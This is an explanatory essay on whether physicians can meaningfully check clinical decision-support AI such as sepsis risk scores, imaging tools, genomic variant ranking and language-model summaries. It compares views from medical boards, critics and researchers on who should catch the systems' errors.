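# Clinical decision-support AI and whether physicians can check it when data are many and time is short

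## What these systems do and what checking them involves

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information, a risk estimate or a recommendation to use in a decision. Hospitals have had simple forms for decades. For example, a program may check prescriptions against a list of dangerous drug combinations and warn the doctor when it finds a match. A Stanford radiologist told Knowable Magazine that doctors override such warnings about half the time. They can do so quickly because the warning applies a rule they already know. Newer systems use machine learning. Developers fit a model to the records of many past patients, and the model computes an estimate for a new one. Many are multi-source systems, which combine several kinds of data, such as images, laboratory results, genomic data, monitor readings and notes.

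The models make mistakes, and hospitals mostly count on a clinician to catch them. This arrangement, in which a clinician must review an AI output before it affects care, is usually called a clinician in the loop. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) calls this clinician the "final filter", and warns that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers. To review an output meaningfully rather than just sign off on it, a clinician needs the information, time, skill and authority to find an error and act on it. How much of each they need depends a good deal on the kind of output.

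### The main kinds of system

Risk scores use data from the electronic health record, the hospital's digital file on each patient. Researchers have examined scores for sepsis especially closely. Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection, and early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want warning of it. Epic Systems, the leading US vendor of electronic records, sells a sepsis prediction model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the model's second version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using that version in August 2025.

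AI systems that read medical images are mostly neural networks. They mark a suspected nodule on a chest scan, outline a tumour, draft a report or move an urgent scan up the radiologist's list. According to Knowable Magazine, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices by early 2026, about three-quarters of them for radiology.

Genomic ranking addresses a different problem, the quantity of data. Sequencing a child's exome, the part of the genome that codes for proteins, turns up far more variants than anyone can study one by one, and usually only one or two explain the illness. The software compares the variants with a list of the child's signs and ranks the most likely causes first. Pan, Danley and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted clinical exome sequencing*, reported on 822 children whose exomes their Pittsburgh laboratory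 had analysed in this way. A ranking is appealing because a clinical exome takes an average of 20 to 40 hours of expert time, by their account.

In neonatal intensive care, the result also has to come fast. About 15% of newborns admitted there have congenital anomalies of genetic origin, according to *Point of Care Testing, Rapid Next Generation Sequencing and Artificial Intelligence*, and standard sequencing can take six to eight weeks. The same review defines rapid sequencing as taking 6 to 15 days and ultra-rapid as taking one to three. *Nanopore long-read sequencing for the critically ill facilitates ultrarapid diagnostics* reports that clinicians at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam offered fast sequencing to 26 critically ill patients, most of them small children, and reached a genetic diagnosis in 11. Results took 5.3 days on average, compared with 18.4 by the usual route. Some specialised centres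 return results within 24 to 72 hours. According to *Genomic Sequencing in Neonatal Encephalopathy and Suspected Hypoxic–Ischaemic Encephalopathy*, results this fast may inform decisions such as whether to escalate a newborn's treatment.

Language models, the newest of these systems, produce text. They summarize a long chart for a nurse taking over a shift, write a consultation note from a recording, or propose a diagnosis with reasons and references.

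These systems are now common in US hospitals. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed a national survey that 2,203 hospitals answered between April and October 2025. About 81% used AI of some kind. Seventy per cent used it to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their illness, 55% to help interpret images and 54% for clinical decision support. Between 26% and 33% used it to summarise charts, depending on the purpose. Seventy-seven per cent used generative AI, which includes language models. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, found that the figure was 31.5% a year earlier.

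One person answered for each hospital, so these figures show that a tool is present somewhere in the hospital but little about how often anyone consults it. Doctors report less use. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% said they used at least one AI application in their practice, but only 28% used chart summaries and 17% assistive diagnosis. Many of those doctors work outside hospitals, and some of the rest may not count a score running in the background of the patient record as something they "use".

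### From raw data to an alert

The path from data to alert is easiest to follow in the Epic model because, in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) described how they installed it at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States.

The model uses data that staff, monitors and laboratories routinely record. Its inputs are age, diagnoses, laboratory values such as white cell count, vital signs such as temperature and heart rate, nursing assessments, drugs given and procedures. Someone at the hospital must first map each input to the local field that holds it. Dutta and colleagues did this, then trained the model on about 250,000 visits to their own hospitals from early 2023.

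Every 15 minutes, the software collects each patient's current values and runs them through a gradient-boosted tree ensemble, which is a long series of small decision trees. Each tree is a short chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the heart rate is above a certain value. Training fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. The trees' combined output becomes a score from 0 to 100, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. A score above a threshold chosen by the hospital sets off the alert.

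Errors can enter at each of these steps, starting with missing data. At Mass General Brigham, the software treated an empty oxygen field as room air, meaning no extra oxygen. That is a sensible guess for most patients. But if a patient is breathing through an oxygen mask that nobody has charted yet, the score is calculated as if his lungs were maintaining his oxygen level unaided, and he seems healthier than he is. Missing blood tests cause a larger gap. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour when no complete blood count is available. At the four sites that Wong and colleagues studied, between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases met the criteria for sepsis inside that window, before the model had produced any usable score.

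The model's performance also depends on the patients. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the threshold had to be 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, even though each site had tuned the model to its own records. Michigan would have missed many more cases if it had used Emory's threshold. Performance also varies between departments in one hospital group. A common measure of performance is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For sepsis within the next eight hours, Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. They attributed the decline to differences between the patients, because nearly everyone in intensive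 care has abnormal readings, which makes patients with sepsis harder to distinguish from the rest.

A model can also learn to rely on the wrong signal. AHRQ gives the example of a sepsis model whose training cases came mostly from intensive care. The model might treat the hospital unit as the warning sign and underestimate the risk for patients on a general ward, whatever their blood pressure.

Sepsis has several standard definitions, so some of what looks like model error is disagreement over what the model should have been predicting. Under Sepsis-3, the definition used to train the Epic model, a patient counts as septic when organ function worsens around the time that clinicians take cultures and give antibiotics. A septic patient whom nobody suspected or treated is therefore not counted as a case in the data. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494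 visits and found sepsis in 2.9%, 2.0% or 1.2% of them, depending on the definition.

A system can also drift, meaning that it gradually loses accuracy as patients, equipment or clinical habits change after training. Dutta and colleagues looked for drift over five and a half months and found none. Their clinicians never saw the scores, however, so the study could not detect drift caused by staff changing their behaviour in response to alerts, which is an important cause. Wong and colleagues, who studied hospitals where the alerts were in use, caution that an alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which helps the patient meet the definition of sepsis and makes the alert look correct. Sepsis rates at their sites stayed in line with earlier years, so the effect was probably not large.

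Language models can fail in another way, by leaving an important allergy out of a summary or including an event that never took place. Neither error makes the prose less smooth. AHRQ cites earlier evaluations in which software that writes notes from recorded consultations introduced errors into 70% of notes, and in which 7.1% of drafted replies to patients carried a risk of severe harm. The 70% figure counts trivial errors along with serious ones, and the tools have changed since. These errors still deserve attention because notes are used to produce later summaries, so an invented sentence in Monday's note can appear in Thursday's summary as if it were part of the patient's history.

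### How often an alert is right

Three measures describe the accuracy of an alert. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition who set off an alert. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition who do not set one off. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. This measure matters most to a doctor who has just received an alert.

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 ward patients develop sepsis, and that the system has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

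| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alert | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Of the 1,000 patients, 20 have sepsis, and the system catches 80% of them, which is 16. It also raises a false alert for 10% of the 980 patients without sepsis, which is 98. Of the 114 alerts, 16 are correct, so the positive predictive value is 14%. This value is low because sepsis is rare in this group, not because the system is badly built. With so many patients who don't have sepsis, even a 10% false-alert rate produces far more false alerts than true ones. If 100 of the 1,000 patients had sepsis, the same system would produce 80 true alerts and 90 false ones, and 47% would be correct.

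The invented figures are close to real ones. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, Wong and colleagues found positive predictive values between 13% and 26%. Dutta and colleagues found that the value never exceeded 50%, even at thresholds that hardly any patient reached. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases but flagged 21% of all visits. Clinicians would have needed to assess almost nine patients to find one with sepsis.

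These figures count each patient once. But doctors see each alert separately, and the score is recalculated every 15 minutes, so the same patient can cross the threshold repeatedly. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that most studies of such models do not validate them comprehensively, and that results differ greatly depending on whether patients or alerts are counted. When Wong and colleagues counted every score above the threshold and checked whether sepsis followed within 12 hours, staff had to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts for each true one. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours substantially reduced the number of alerts, but most of those that remained were still false.

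The table also shows why experience is a poor guide to when to trust the system. A doctor who dismissed all 114 alerts unread would be right 98 times, and one who never checked further on patients without an alert would be right 882 times out of 886. Both habits would seem to work well on most days, but together they would miss all 20 patients with sepsis.

### Checking one warning in intensive care

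In an invented example, a 67-year-old man is in intensive care two days after heart bypass surgery. At 3.15 in the morning his sepsis score rises from 22 to 41, past the unit's threshold of 35. The alert lists a few of the values behind the score: blood pressure 88/50, heart rate 112, temperature 38.1 °C, a high white cell count and a raised lactate, which is often a sign that tissues are short of oxygen. What would the doctor on duty have to do to check the warning?

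She might start with the monitor. The low pressure came from a catheter in an artery at the wrist, and its waveform looks flattened, so the reading may be too low. A cuff on the other arm gives 104/58. She then checks the drug chart. He had a steroid during the operation, which raises the white cell count, and he is on an adrenaline infusion, which raises lactate even without an infection. He is also getting regular paracetamol, so his fever may be higher than it looks. She has to trace the laboratory results back to before the surgery. The white cell count is high but lower than yesterday's, while creatinine, a measure of kidney function, has risen by half.

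The ventilator record shows that he has needed more oxygen since midnight. She reads the chest X-ray report and opens the image, where she sees a shadow at the base of the left lung. It could be pneumonia or just a patch of collapsed lung, which is common after this operation. Yesterday's sputum culture is still pending. A physiotherapist's note from the evening, four screens down, mentions thick secretions. She then goes to the bed to look at the wound and catheter sites and feel his abdomen.

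The physician now has to interpret these findings together. Fever, a fast heart rate and a high white cell count are all common after bypass surgery. Bleeding or poor heart function could explain the blood pressure and kidney results. The oxygen level, the secretions and the shadow on the chest image point towards pneumonia. She may well take cultures and start antibiotics, though a sensible colleague might prefer to repeat the blood tests in two hours.

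She has found one bad input, the blood pressure. She cannot tell whether the score would have stayed below 35 with the correct value, because she has no way to rerun the model. A clean examination would not settle whether the score is right, because the score is a forecast. If she finds no infection at half past three, the patient may still be septic by nine. *The Cognitive Transaction* (Warner, Stucky and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in the operating theatre, where clinicians must act on a prediction they cannot verify at the time, about an event that may never happen.

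### Inputs, inference and a fresh conclusion

That night the doctor combined three activities that are often all called "checking". Checking the inputs means asking whether the data are correct, complete, current and from the right patient. Checking the inference means asking whether the output follows from those data, including which values counted, how heavily, and whether the model suits a patient like this one. Reaching a conclusion independently means setting the output aside and judging the case from the evidence. This gives a second opinion on the patient, but a disagreement between the two does not show where the model went wrong, or even that the model, rather than the doctor, is wrong.

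A doctor can check a laboratory trend in moments. If the software flags a creatinine that has risen by half since admission, the doctor looks at the two numbers, confirms that both samples are the patient's, and repeats the arithmetic. Warner and colleagues make a similar point about the pulse oximeter, the clip that measures oxygen in the blood. If it reads 88%, the anaesthetist can verify and treat the patient's physical state. A computed risk of 0.73 instead describes a statistical relationship in a group of past patients whom the anaesthetist did not choose, based on features that may be hidden.

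A radiologist can see whether the patient moved during the scan, and can look at the spot the software marked and judge independently whether it is a nodule. The radiologist cannot see how the network got from the pixels to the mark, which matters mainly when the finding is hard to see. Charles Kahn, who edits a radiology journal on AI, told Knowable Magazine that the radiologist then cannot tell whether the software has made a false call or picked up something too subtle for the eye. Checking a mark is also much quicker than checking for findings the software failed to mark, which requires reading the whole scan.

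How thoroughly a genomic ranking is checked depends on how far down the list someone reads. Pan and colleagues' laboratory checked the flagged variants thoroughly, reviewing each one by hand, classifying it under published professional guidelines and confirming many of the results with a second laboratory method. The software had flagged all but two of the 152 disease-causing variants reported in the diagnosed children and placed 75% among its ten most likely. The two it missed lay in stretches of DNA that closely resemble other stretches, which weakened the signal. *The genomic medicine center Karolinska 10-year report on genome sequencing* gives comparable results from Stockholm. The software ranked 35% of 3,042 known disease-causing variants first, and only 20 fell below position 50, roughly where routine manual review stops.

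These are strong results, but both laboratories could count only variants that somebody eventually found. Neither figure would include a variant that the software ranked low and no other filter picked up. To rule out such misses, an analyst would have to go through the exome without the ranking, which would take the hours of expert work that the software was meant to save. This checking is also done by a laboratory specialist, and a neonatologist who receives the report at the cotside can do little more than consider whether the diagnosis fits the baby.

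A combined score is the hardest output to check. The doctor can check some inputs, as with the blood pressure, but a model may use dozens and the alert shows only a handful. She cannot check the inference because no one can follow hundreds of small decision trees in their head, and she usually has no access to the training data. She can still reach her own conclusion about the patient, but that required her to review seven parts of the record and go to the bedside. How long clinicians have for such work, and how accurate they are when they lack that time, must be measured.

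Language models seem easier to check because they write out reasons. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) divides the task into three steps: confirming that the cited sources exist and contain what the answer attributes to them, judging whether the model has interpreted them properly, and deciding whether the conclusion follows and suits the patient. The first step is simple, but the conclusion may not follow or suit the patient even when every citation is sound. A physician who has completed all three steps has largely rebuilt the argument, and Ashoo, himself a physician, asks how much work the software has saved. He also notes that the model generates its explanation the same way it generates its answer, so the explanation may not show how the model reached that answer. Physicians can find invented statements in a chart summary by comparing each sentence with the record, but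 they have to read the full record to notice what the summary left out.

### Names for misplaced reliance

Since a full check is often slow or impossible, clinicians have to decide how far to rely on the output, and they can rely on it too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to rely on the absence of a warning, despite evidence against it. It can lead to commission errors and omission errors. A commission error is acting on automated advice that is wrong, as when the doctor treats the bypass patient for sepsis because of the alert, despite signs that he is actually bleeding. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no warning, which could happen with the four patients in the table whose sepsis raised no alert.

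Automation neglect, the opposite fault, is giving automated advice less weight than its accuracy warrants. Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less to alerts after many have been false or unhelpful. Sources use such terms differently. For example, AHRQ uses "automation complacency" to mean lax monitoring of a reliable system, while Knowable Magazine applies it to trusting a scan that the software has wrongly marked as clear.

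An outside observer cannot easily tell which of these is at work, or whether any is. When 14% of alerts are correct, a doctor who acts on one in seven is acting on about the right number, provided she picks the right ones. Warner and colleagues add that a clinician who departs from a model's advice may have noticed something the model had no access to, such as the patient's manner or a pattern familiar from thousands of earlier cases. Counting how often doctors agree with the software is not enough to distinguish that kind of judgement from neglect, because one also has to know which outputs were wrong.

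## Three views on who should catch the system's errors

Medical boards and many doctors expect the clinician treating the patient to catch wrong outputs before they cause harm. Critics reply that clinicians will miss too many errors to be the main protection, and that developers and hospitals should take more of the responsibility. Others would give doctors and programs separate work instead of having them judge the same case together.

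All three camps would keep clinicians involved, but they disagree about what should protect someone like the bypass patient, whose sepsis score was based partly on a faulty blood pressure reading.

### The treating clinician should check and decide

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), the national body for the state boards that license and discipline US physicians, adopted a policy on AI in April 2024. The policy, *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*, treats AI as a tool. Doctors already answer for the tools they use, so under the policy a physician who uses AI is "ultimately responsible" for that use and accountable for any harm that follows.

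FSMB expects physicians to know a tool's design and training data well enough to judge how reliable it is. If they follow a recommendation, they should be ready to give their own reason for doing so. Even when the patient does well, following it without one may fall below the standard of care, the conduct the law expects of a reasonably competent clinician. If they depart from the recommendation, they should record why, and the reason should generally be that following it would not have met that standard. They may not ignore an output, because the record has to show what they did with it.

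Under this policy, the doctor in intensive care could not give antibiotics just because the score had passed 35. She would need to cite clinical signs, such as the patient's rising need for oxygen and thick secretions. If she chose to wait two hours and repeat the blood tests, she would have to record her reasons. This is a fair demand for one alert, but most sepsis alerts are false, and writing reasons for all of them would soon take a lot of time.

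FSMB recognised that some models are too complex for anyone to follow, but it did not want to forbid them because they may still help patients. A doctor who cannot explain step by step how a model reached its output should still offer "a reasonable interpretation" of the process, and say why following or ignoring the output met the standard of care. Justifying the treatment is ordinary medical reasoning, but interpreting the model honestly is harder. The doctor could say that low blood pressure and raised lactate had pushed the score up, but she could not check whether this was true.

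The policy also reflects the limits of the boards' power. They regulate physicians and have no authority over software, so their rules were likely to put most of the duties on physicians. FSMB does ask hospitals that choose AI tools to teach physicians about them, share reports on their performance and regularly review how well they work. It also asks developers to build tools that a board can audit. FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026) describes a group that will draft recommendations or model guidelines, particularly for AI that performs clinical functions with little or no direct physician supervision. Rules written around a supervising physician do not easily cover such systems.

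The World Health Organization (WHO) takes a similar position, based on the principle of human autonomy. In its 2021 guidance on AI for health, it wrote that people should remain in control of health systems and medical decisions. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* lists transparency, accountability, inclusiveness and safety as WHO's other principles. But WHO does not leave everything to the doctor. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, its guidance treats managing AI risk as an ongoing governance task that a single technical review cannot complete.

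Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School make an argument that relies much less on doctors noticing errors. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) quotes at length from their commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They accept that AI can already match or exceed doctors at some tasks, such as diagnosis from written cases and electronic records. But a diagnosis does not determine the treatment, because choosing one means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept.

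Suppose a man with an irregular heartbeat lives alone and falls most months. Software might follow the guidelines and recommend a blood thinner to prevent a stroke. But he may fear bleeding alone after a fall more than a stroke, and making the model more accurate would not settle which risk he should take. Parsons and Rodman point out that trials and guidelines are skewed towards the kinds of people who took part in the studies, while real patients often have several illnesses, difficult circumstances or different goals. Good medicine therefore often departs from the technically correct answer, and "someone must answer for that deviation".

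Their other premise is that a clinician who will answer for the result, and who expects to see the patient again, weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". In their view, software can improve the information behind a decision but cannot take responsibility for the outcome. They conclude that being accountable will remain the clinician's role, however accurate AI becomes at diagnosis.

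They add that ownership is real only when the clinician still reasons about the decision and has a stake in the outcome. A doctor who approves forty recommendations an hour without thinking about them would not own those decisions in this sense, even if a court would hold him liable for every one.

Many people in medicine hold some version of this position. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 papers, found 27 on the ethics of accountability, and agreement across 13 papers that the clinician remains responsible. In *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, an interview study in cancer care, several participants firmly placed responsibility on themselves. One said that an error is "always on the radiologist, not on the AI".

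Vaidya (2026), in *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*, reported on a Gallup poll published that November in which over half of US adults were comfortable with AI making diagnosis and treatment decisions, but only if a clinician could review and override them. Patients were also more open to AI making these decisions than their providers assumed.

Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026) is based on a June survey of 3,488 US adults. *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026) reports that 60% would be uncomfortable if their provider relied on AI for their diagnosis and treatment, and 30% would be comfortable. Gallup's question included a clinician's power to override the software, which may explain much of the difference between the two polls. Answers also varied by task. For translating health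 information, 52% accepted AI with human review and another 26% accepted it without.

These polls measure what people want, not whether a clinician's review protects anyone. Many people who want that review have reservations about the clinicians who would do it. In Pew's survey, only 26% had high confidence in how doctors handle AI in healthcare, while 25% had little or none.

### Vigilance should not be the main safeguard

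Doubts about this arrangement are older than medical AI. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published "Ironies of Automation", a paper about people who supervise automated industrial plants. She observed that engineers install an automatic controller because it does a job better than a person, and then ask a person to make sure it is working properly. But even a motivated person cannot watch closely for much more than half an hour when almost nothing happens. Skills also fade without use, so an operator who suddenly has to take over may be out of practice. And when a computer weighs more variables than a person can, or weighs them faster, the operator cannot check each decision as it comes and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

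AHRQ warns that hospital clinicians may become less watchful if a model rarely makes errors, and miss the few that occur. It calls this "vigilance decrement". It also warns that doctors may not think of a rarer diagnosis once a plausible one is on the screen, and may check an output less carefully when it agrees with what they already suspected.

Reviewers get less practice at catching errors as a tool improves. As a rough example, if a doctor reviews 40 outputs a day and one in 200 is wrong, she will see about one error in a five-day week. If the developer improves the tool until one output in 2,000 is wrong, she will see about one every ten weeks. If her detection rate then drops from 80% to 40%, she will still miss fewer errors. In 2,000 outputs, the old tool would make ten errors and she would miss two. The new tool would make one, and she would miss 0.6 on average. A better tool can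 therefore make patients safer even as the reviewer's vigilance declines, but a hospital should not count on her to catch the errors that remain.

Sepsis alerts, by contrast, are wrong so often that alert fatigue is the greater danger. A clinician's review can therefore fail whether a tool is nearly always right or usually wrong.

In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, published in JAMA, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) warn against relying too heavily on clinicians' watchfulness to make AI safe, because people are apt to err.

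A physician who notices a likely error must also decide whether to override the tool. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the thyroid clinic. An endocrinologist sees a nodule on ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If he accepts the flag, the patient may undergo unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If he overrides it, he has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If the tool then turns out to be right, the patient's care has been delayed and the endocrinologist may be liable.

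Even a doctor who is good at spotting errors, and who has checked the output and formed his own opinion, might still follow the system's flag, because overriding it would take more time and expose him to more blame.

Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that the FDA, the European Union and WHO all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. The recommendation covers very different products, from unregulated risk scores, which hospitals often build themselves, to image readers that regulators treat as medical devices. In each case it rests on what Toro-Tobon and colleagues call "a fragile assumption" that clinicians already short of time and attention can care for patients and also reliably correct the errors of complex software. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) argue more bluntly in the *Lancet* essay *Who's really in the loop?* that time pressure, automation bias and institutional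 constraints often reduce the review to a cursory approval, which reassures people more than it protects them.

The critics' remaining premise is that clinicians lack control over the system. As *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* points out, a clinician cannot inspect the training data, modify an update or independently detect drift. Detecting drift requires comparing results across hundreds of patients, and a doctor treating individual patients never sees that comparison. The critics conclude that the people who can examine and change a system should do most of the work of keeping it safe.

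None of the three views would simply remove the clinician. Adler-Milstein and colleagues suggest ways of designing systems so that human vigilance works better. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen, who say that meaningful review requires knowledge of the system and a practical ability to intervene, as well as time and authority. A hospital would have to plan for these when it buys a system and maintain them until it retires the system. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds that the clinician must be able to carry on safely when the software is unavailable. This is demanding because clinicians have to keep doing the task by hand from time to time.

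Pan, Liu and Liu propose a more detailed plan for language models in *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*. A hospital would sort tasks by how badly an error could hurt the patient, whether anyone could reverse it in time, how uncertain the output is and whether bias might distort it. A task with reversible errors and little uncertainty would get a brief check. For a riskier task, the physician would have to reason independently and attest to the result, sometimes with a second reviewer.

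Under this plan, software could send monitoring reminders on its own, within set rules. It could also suggest possible diagnoses, but a physician would have to accept, change or reject them before anyone acted on them. Physicians would still make final diagnoses, set chemotherapy doses and decide whether to withhold urgent care. Each party would be responsible for what it controls, so physicians would answer for their judgement in individual cases, hospitals for local testing and monitoring, and developers for the model's design and known limitations.

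Pan, Liu and Liu built this plan from earlier literature and have not tested it. They concede that it could disrupt work and cause alert fatigue of its own. It also reserves the most demanding review for urgent, irreversible decisions, which are often the ones doctors have the least time for.

Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, doubts that enough suitable reviewers exist. According to Michigan Law's description of his paper, he argues that clinicians are often unavailable for oversight, ineffective at it, or both. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports his warning that rushed care, which is most common where money is short, leaves little room for careful oversight. For now, he would give clinicians who oversee AI clear and limited roles, with training and support. In the longer term, he wants regulators and medical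 organisations to evaluate AI systems as tools that can work without constant supervision.

### Clinicians and AI should have separate roles

Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and Eric Topol, a physician-scientist at Scripps Research, argue that radiology should start dividing work between AI and humans now. Their editorial appeared in July 2025 in *Radiology*, a journal of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), and RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) sets out their case.

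Radiology departments have mostly tried AI as an assistant. The software marks a scan, and the radiologist considers the mark while reading it. According to Topol, several recent studies of generative AI and physicians have not found that the two together outperform either alone, contrary to what many people expected. Rajpurkar thinks this is because radiologists do not know when to trust the software and when to trust themselves, so they disregard some good suggestions and follow some bad ones. Rajpurkar and Topol do not think the evidence supports complete automation either. If doctors and software work poorly when they judge the same thing together, and neither should do everything, the remaining option is to give them different tasks.

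They propose three workflows:

- **AI-first:** Software does an opening part of the work, such as gathering the relevant history from the electronic record. The radiologist then interprets the scan.
- **Doctor-first:** The radiologist begins the diagnosis, and software follows with tasks such as generating the report and recommending follow-up.
- **Case allocation:** Cases are divided according to their complexity and clarity. Software alone handles some, a radiologist alone handles others, and the two share the rest.

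A hospital could use more than one of these approaches. For example, a trauma centre might choose AI-first for chest X-rays overnight and doctor-first when teaching residents.

Two of these workflows still leave much of the checking to clinicians. A radiologist who works AI-first relies on a history that may omit an earlier cancer, and would have to open the full record to find out. In a doctor-first department, someone still has to read the draft report. Case allocation can remove the clinician entirely, because a screening system could clear normal scans and pass on only the abnormal ones. No radiologist would see a scan that the software wrongly cleared, so patients would have to be protected by testing the system beforehand and monitoring it afterwards.

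Rajpurkar and Topol want pilot programmes in working departments to measure accuracy, efficiency, radiologists' satisfaction and later outcomes, and they want hospitals to share the results openly. They also suggest clinical certification for AI systems, perhaps by independent bodies, because judging how a tool fits into daily work goes beyond the FDA's traditional role.

In July 2025 Rajpurkar said that AI could not yet manage the range of tasks a senior medical resident handles, and that the whole discussion would change once it could. By May 2026, *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) had reported that, on complex medical reasoning tasks, AI systems alone can outperform people who have access to the same systems. It also cautioned that such tests do not cover the breadth or depth of clinical practice.

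The work is relatively easy to divide in radiology, since a case usually arrives as a set of images with a question attached. It is harder to divide in intensive care, where the bypass patient's blood pressure, drugs and cultures change by the hour and each affects how a doctor interprets the others. It is not obvious which part of his care a hospital could hand over entirely to the system.

### How they answer one another

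People who want the treating clinician to catch the system's errors worry that if responsibility is shared, no one will take it. In *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, a focus group study, some participants warned that patients may not know who is responsible for their care. Having a single accountable provider fits the relationship patients already have with a doctor.

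Another participant, a provider, described a hospital that installs a model and forgets about it. Six months later the model breaks, and clinicians start prescribing the wrong thing. The provider thought the hospital should be held responsible for failing to monitor the model. These positions are largely compatible. One doctor can be responsible to the patient for her treatment while the hospital is responsible for the condition of its software, much as it is for its infusion pumps.

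The harder disagreement is whether a duty to check makes people better at checking. The boards can argue that a doctor who is responsible for an error has a reason to look for it, and that she may look less carefully if someone else has that duty. Critics can reply that motivation helps only with errors that effort could reveal. It might lead the doctor in intensive care to take a second blood pressure reading, but it would not let her rerun the model. Ashoo thinks FSMB's expectation made sense in 2024, but questions whether physicians can still meet it, given later research on missed errors.

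Parsons and Rodman have a better answer to the critics. Even if doctors miss most of a model's errors, it does not follow that someone else should decide what risks a patient takes. The critics mostly accept this. Pan, Liu and Liu, for example, leave treatment decisions with physicians and give patients the final say where their values and preferences are at stake. But the condition that Parsons and Rodman attach also supports the critics. A doctor who has ninety seconds for a recommendation that would take twenty minutes to think through is not really reasoning about it, and her accountability is only formal. Anyone who wants doctors to be responsible for their decisions therefore has a reason to care about staffing and workload.

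Other critics point to a gap between responsibility and influence. Two papers in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* observed that clinicians remain responsible in principle, while vendors, developers and workflow designers increasingly shape the decision. *From Algorithm to Bedside* adds that manufacturers often disclaim legal liability, while clinicians remain exposed to it. Even Medical Protection (2025), which defends doctors in legal disputes, now discusses the limits of human sign-off, although its own framework relies on it.

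Rajpurkar and Topol could tell the critics that better training and more time would still leave the radiologist weighing a second opinion of unknown quality. More time for review also reduces the labour the software was meant to save. The critics can answer that case allocation requires even more trust in the software, because it must recognise which cases are clear enough to handle alone. When the system is confident but wrong, it will keep the case that a radiologist most needed to see. Someone would still have to audit a sample of the cleared scans, so the hospital would need much of the monitoring the critics already recommend.

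Separating the roles conflicts less with Parsons and Rodman's argument. Reading an image and choosing a treatment are different tasks, and a hospital could let software clear normal chest X-rays while doctors decide what to do about the abnormal ones. But the tasks sometimes overlap. Whether a tiny nodule counts as "normal" depends partly on how much worry and how many repeat scans a patient would accept to have it followed up, and patients differ on that.

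### The facts that would decide between them

No experiment can establish whether patients are owed a person who is accountable for their treatment, but most of the remaining disagreement depends on things researchers can measure.

The most basic of these is detection, or how often clinicians notice that an output is wrong. The boards' policy works as a safeguard only if clinicians notice errors often enough. But a high detection rate would not be sufficient proof that it works, because a doctor who rejected every recommendation would catch every error and lose the benefit of the correct ones. A study therefore also has to count how often clinicians reject good advice.

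The answer could depend on how much time doctors have. If they find most errors in twenty minutes but few in two, the problem is their working conditions, and hospitals could fix that by hiring more staff or showing each doctor fewer outputs. If they miss the errors even with ample time, extra staff will not help much. The number of data sources also matters because each one takes time to open and compare.

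Critics who want to improve the loop especially need to know whether explanations, warnings and training help clinicians tell good outputs from bad ones. These aids might also make bad outputs more persuasive. If the aids do little, the case for dividing the work becomes stronger.

The argument for separate roles also depends on whether a doctor and a program perform better together than either does alone. If they reliably do, a hospital that separates them loses accuracy. Joint performance differs from error detection, because a doctor who misses most of the program's errors might still do better with it than without it, provided that it corrects more mistakes than it introduces.

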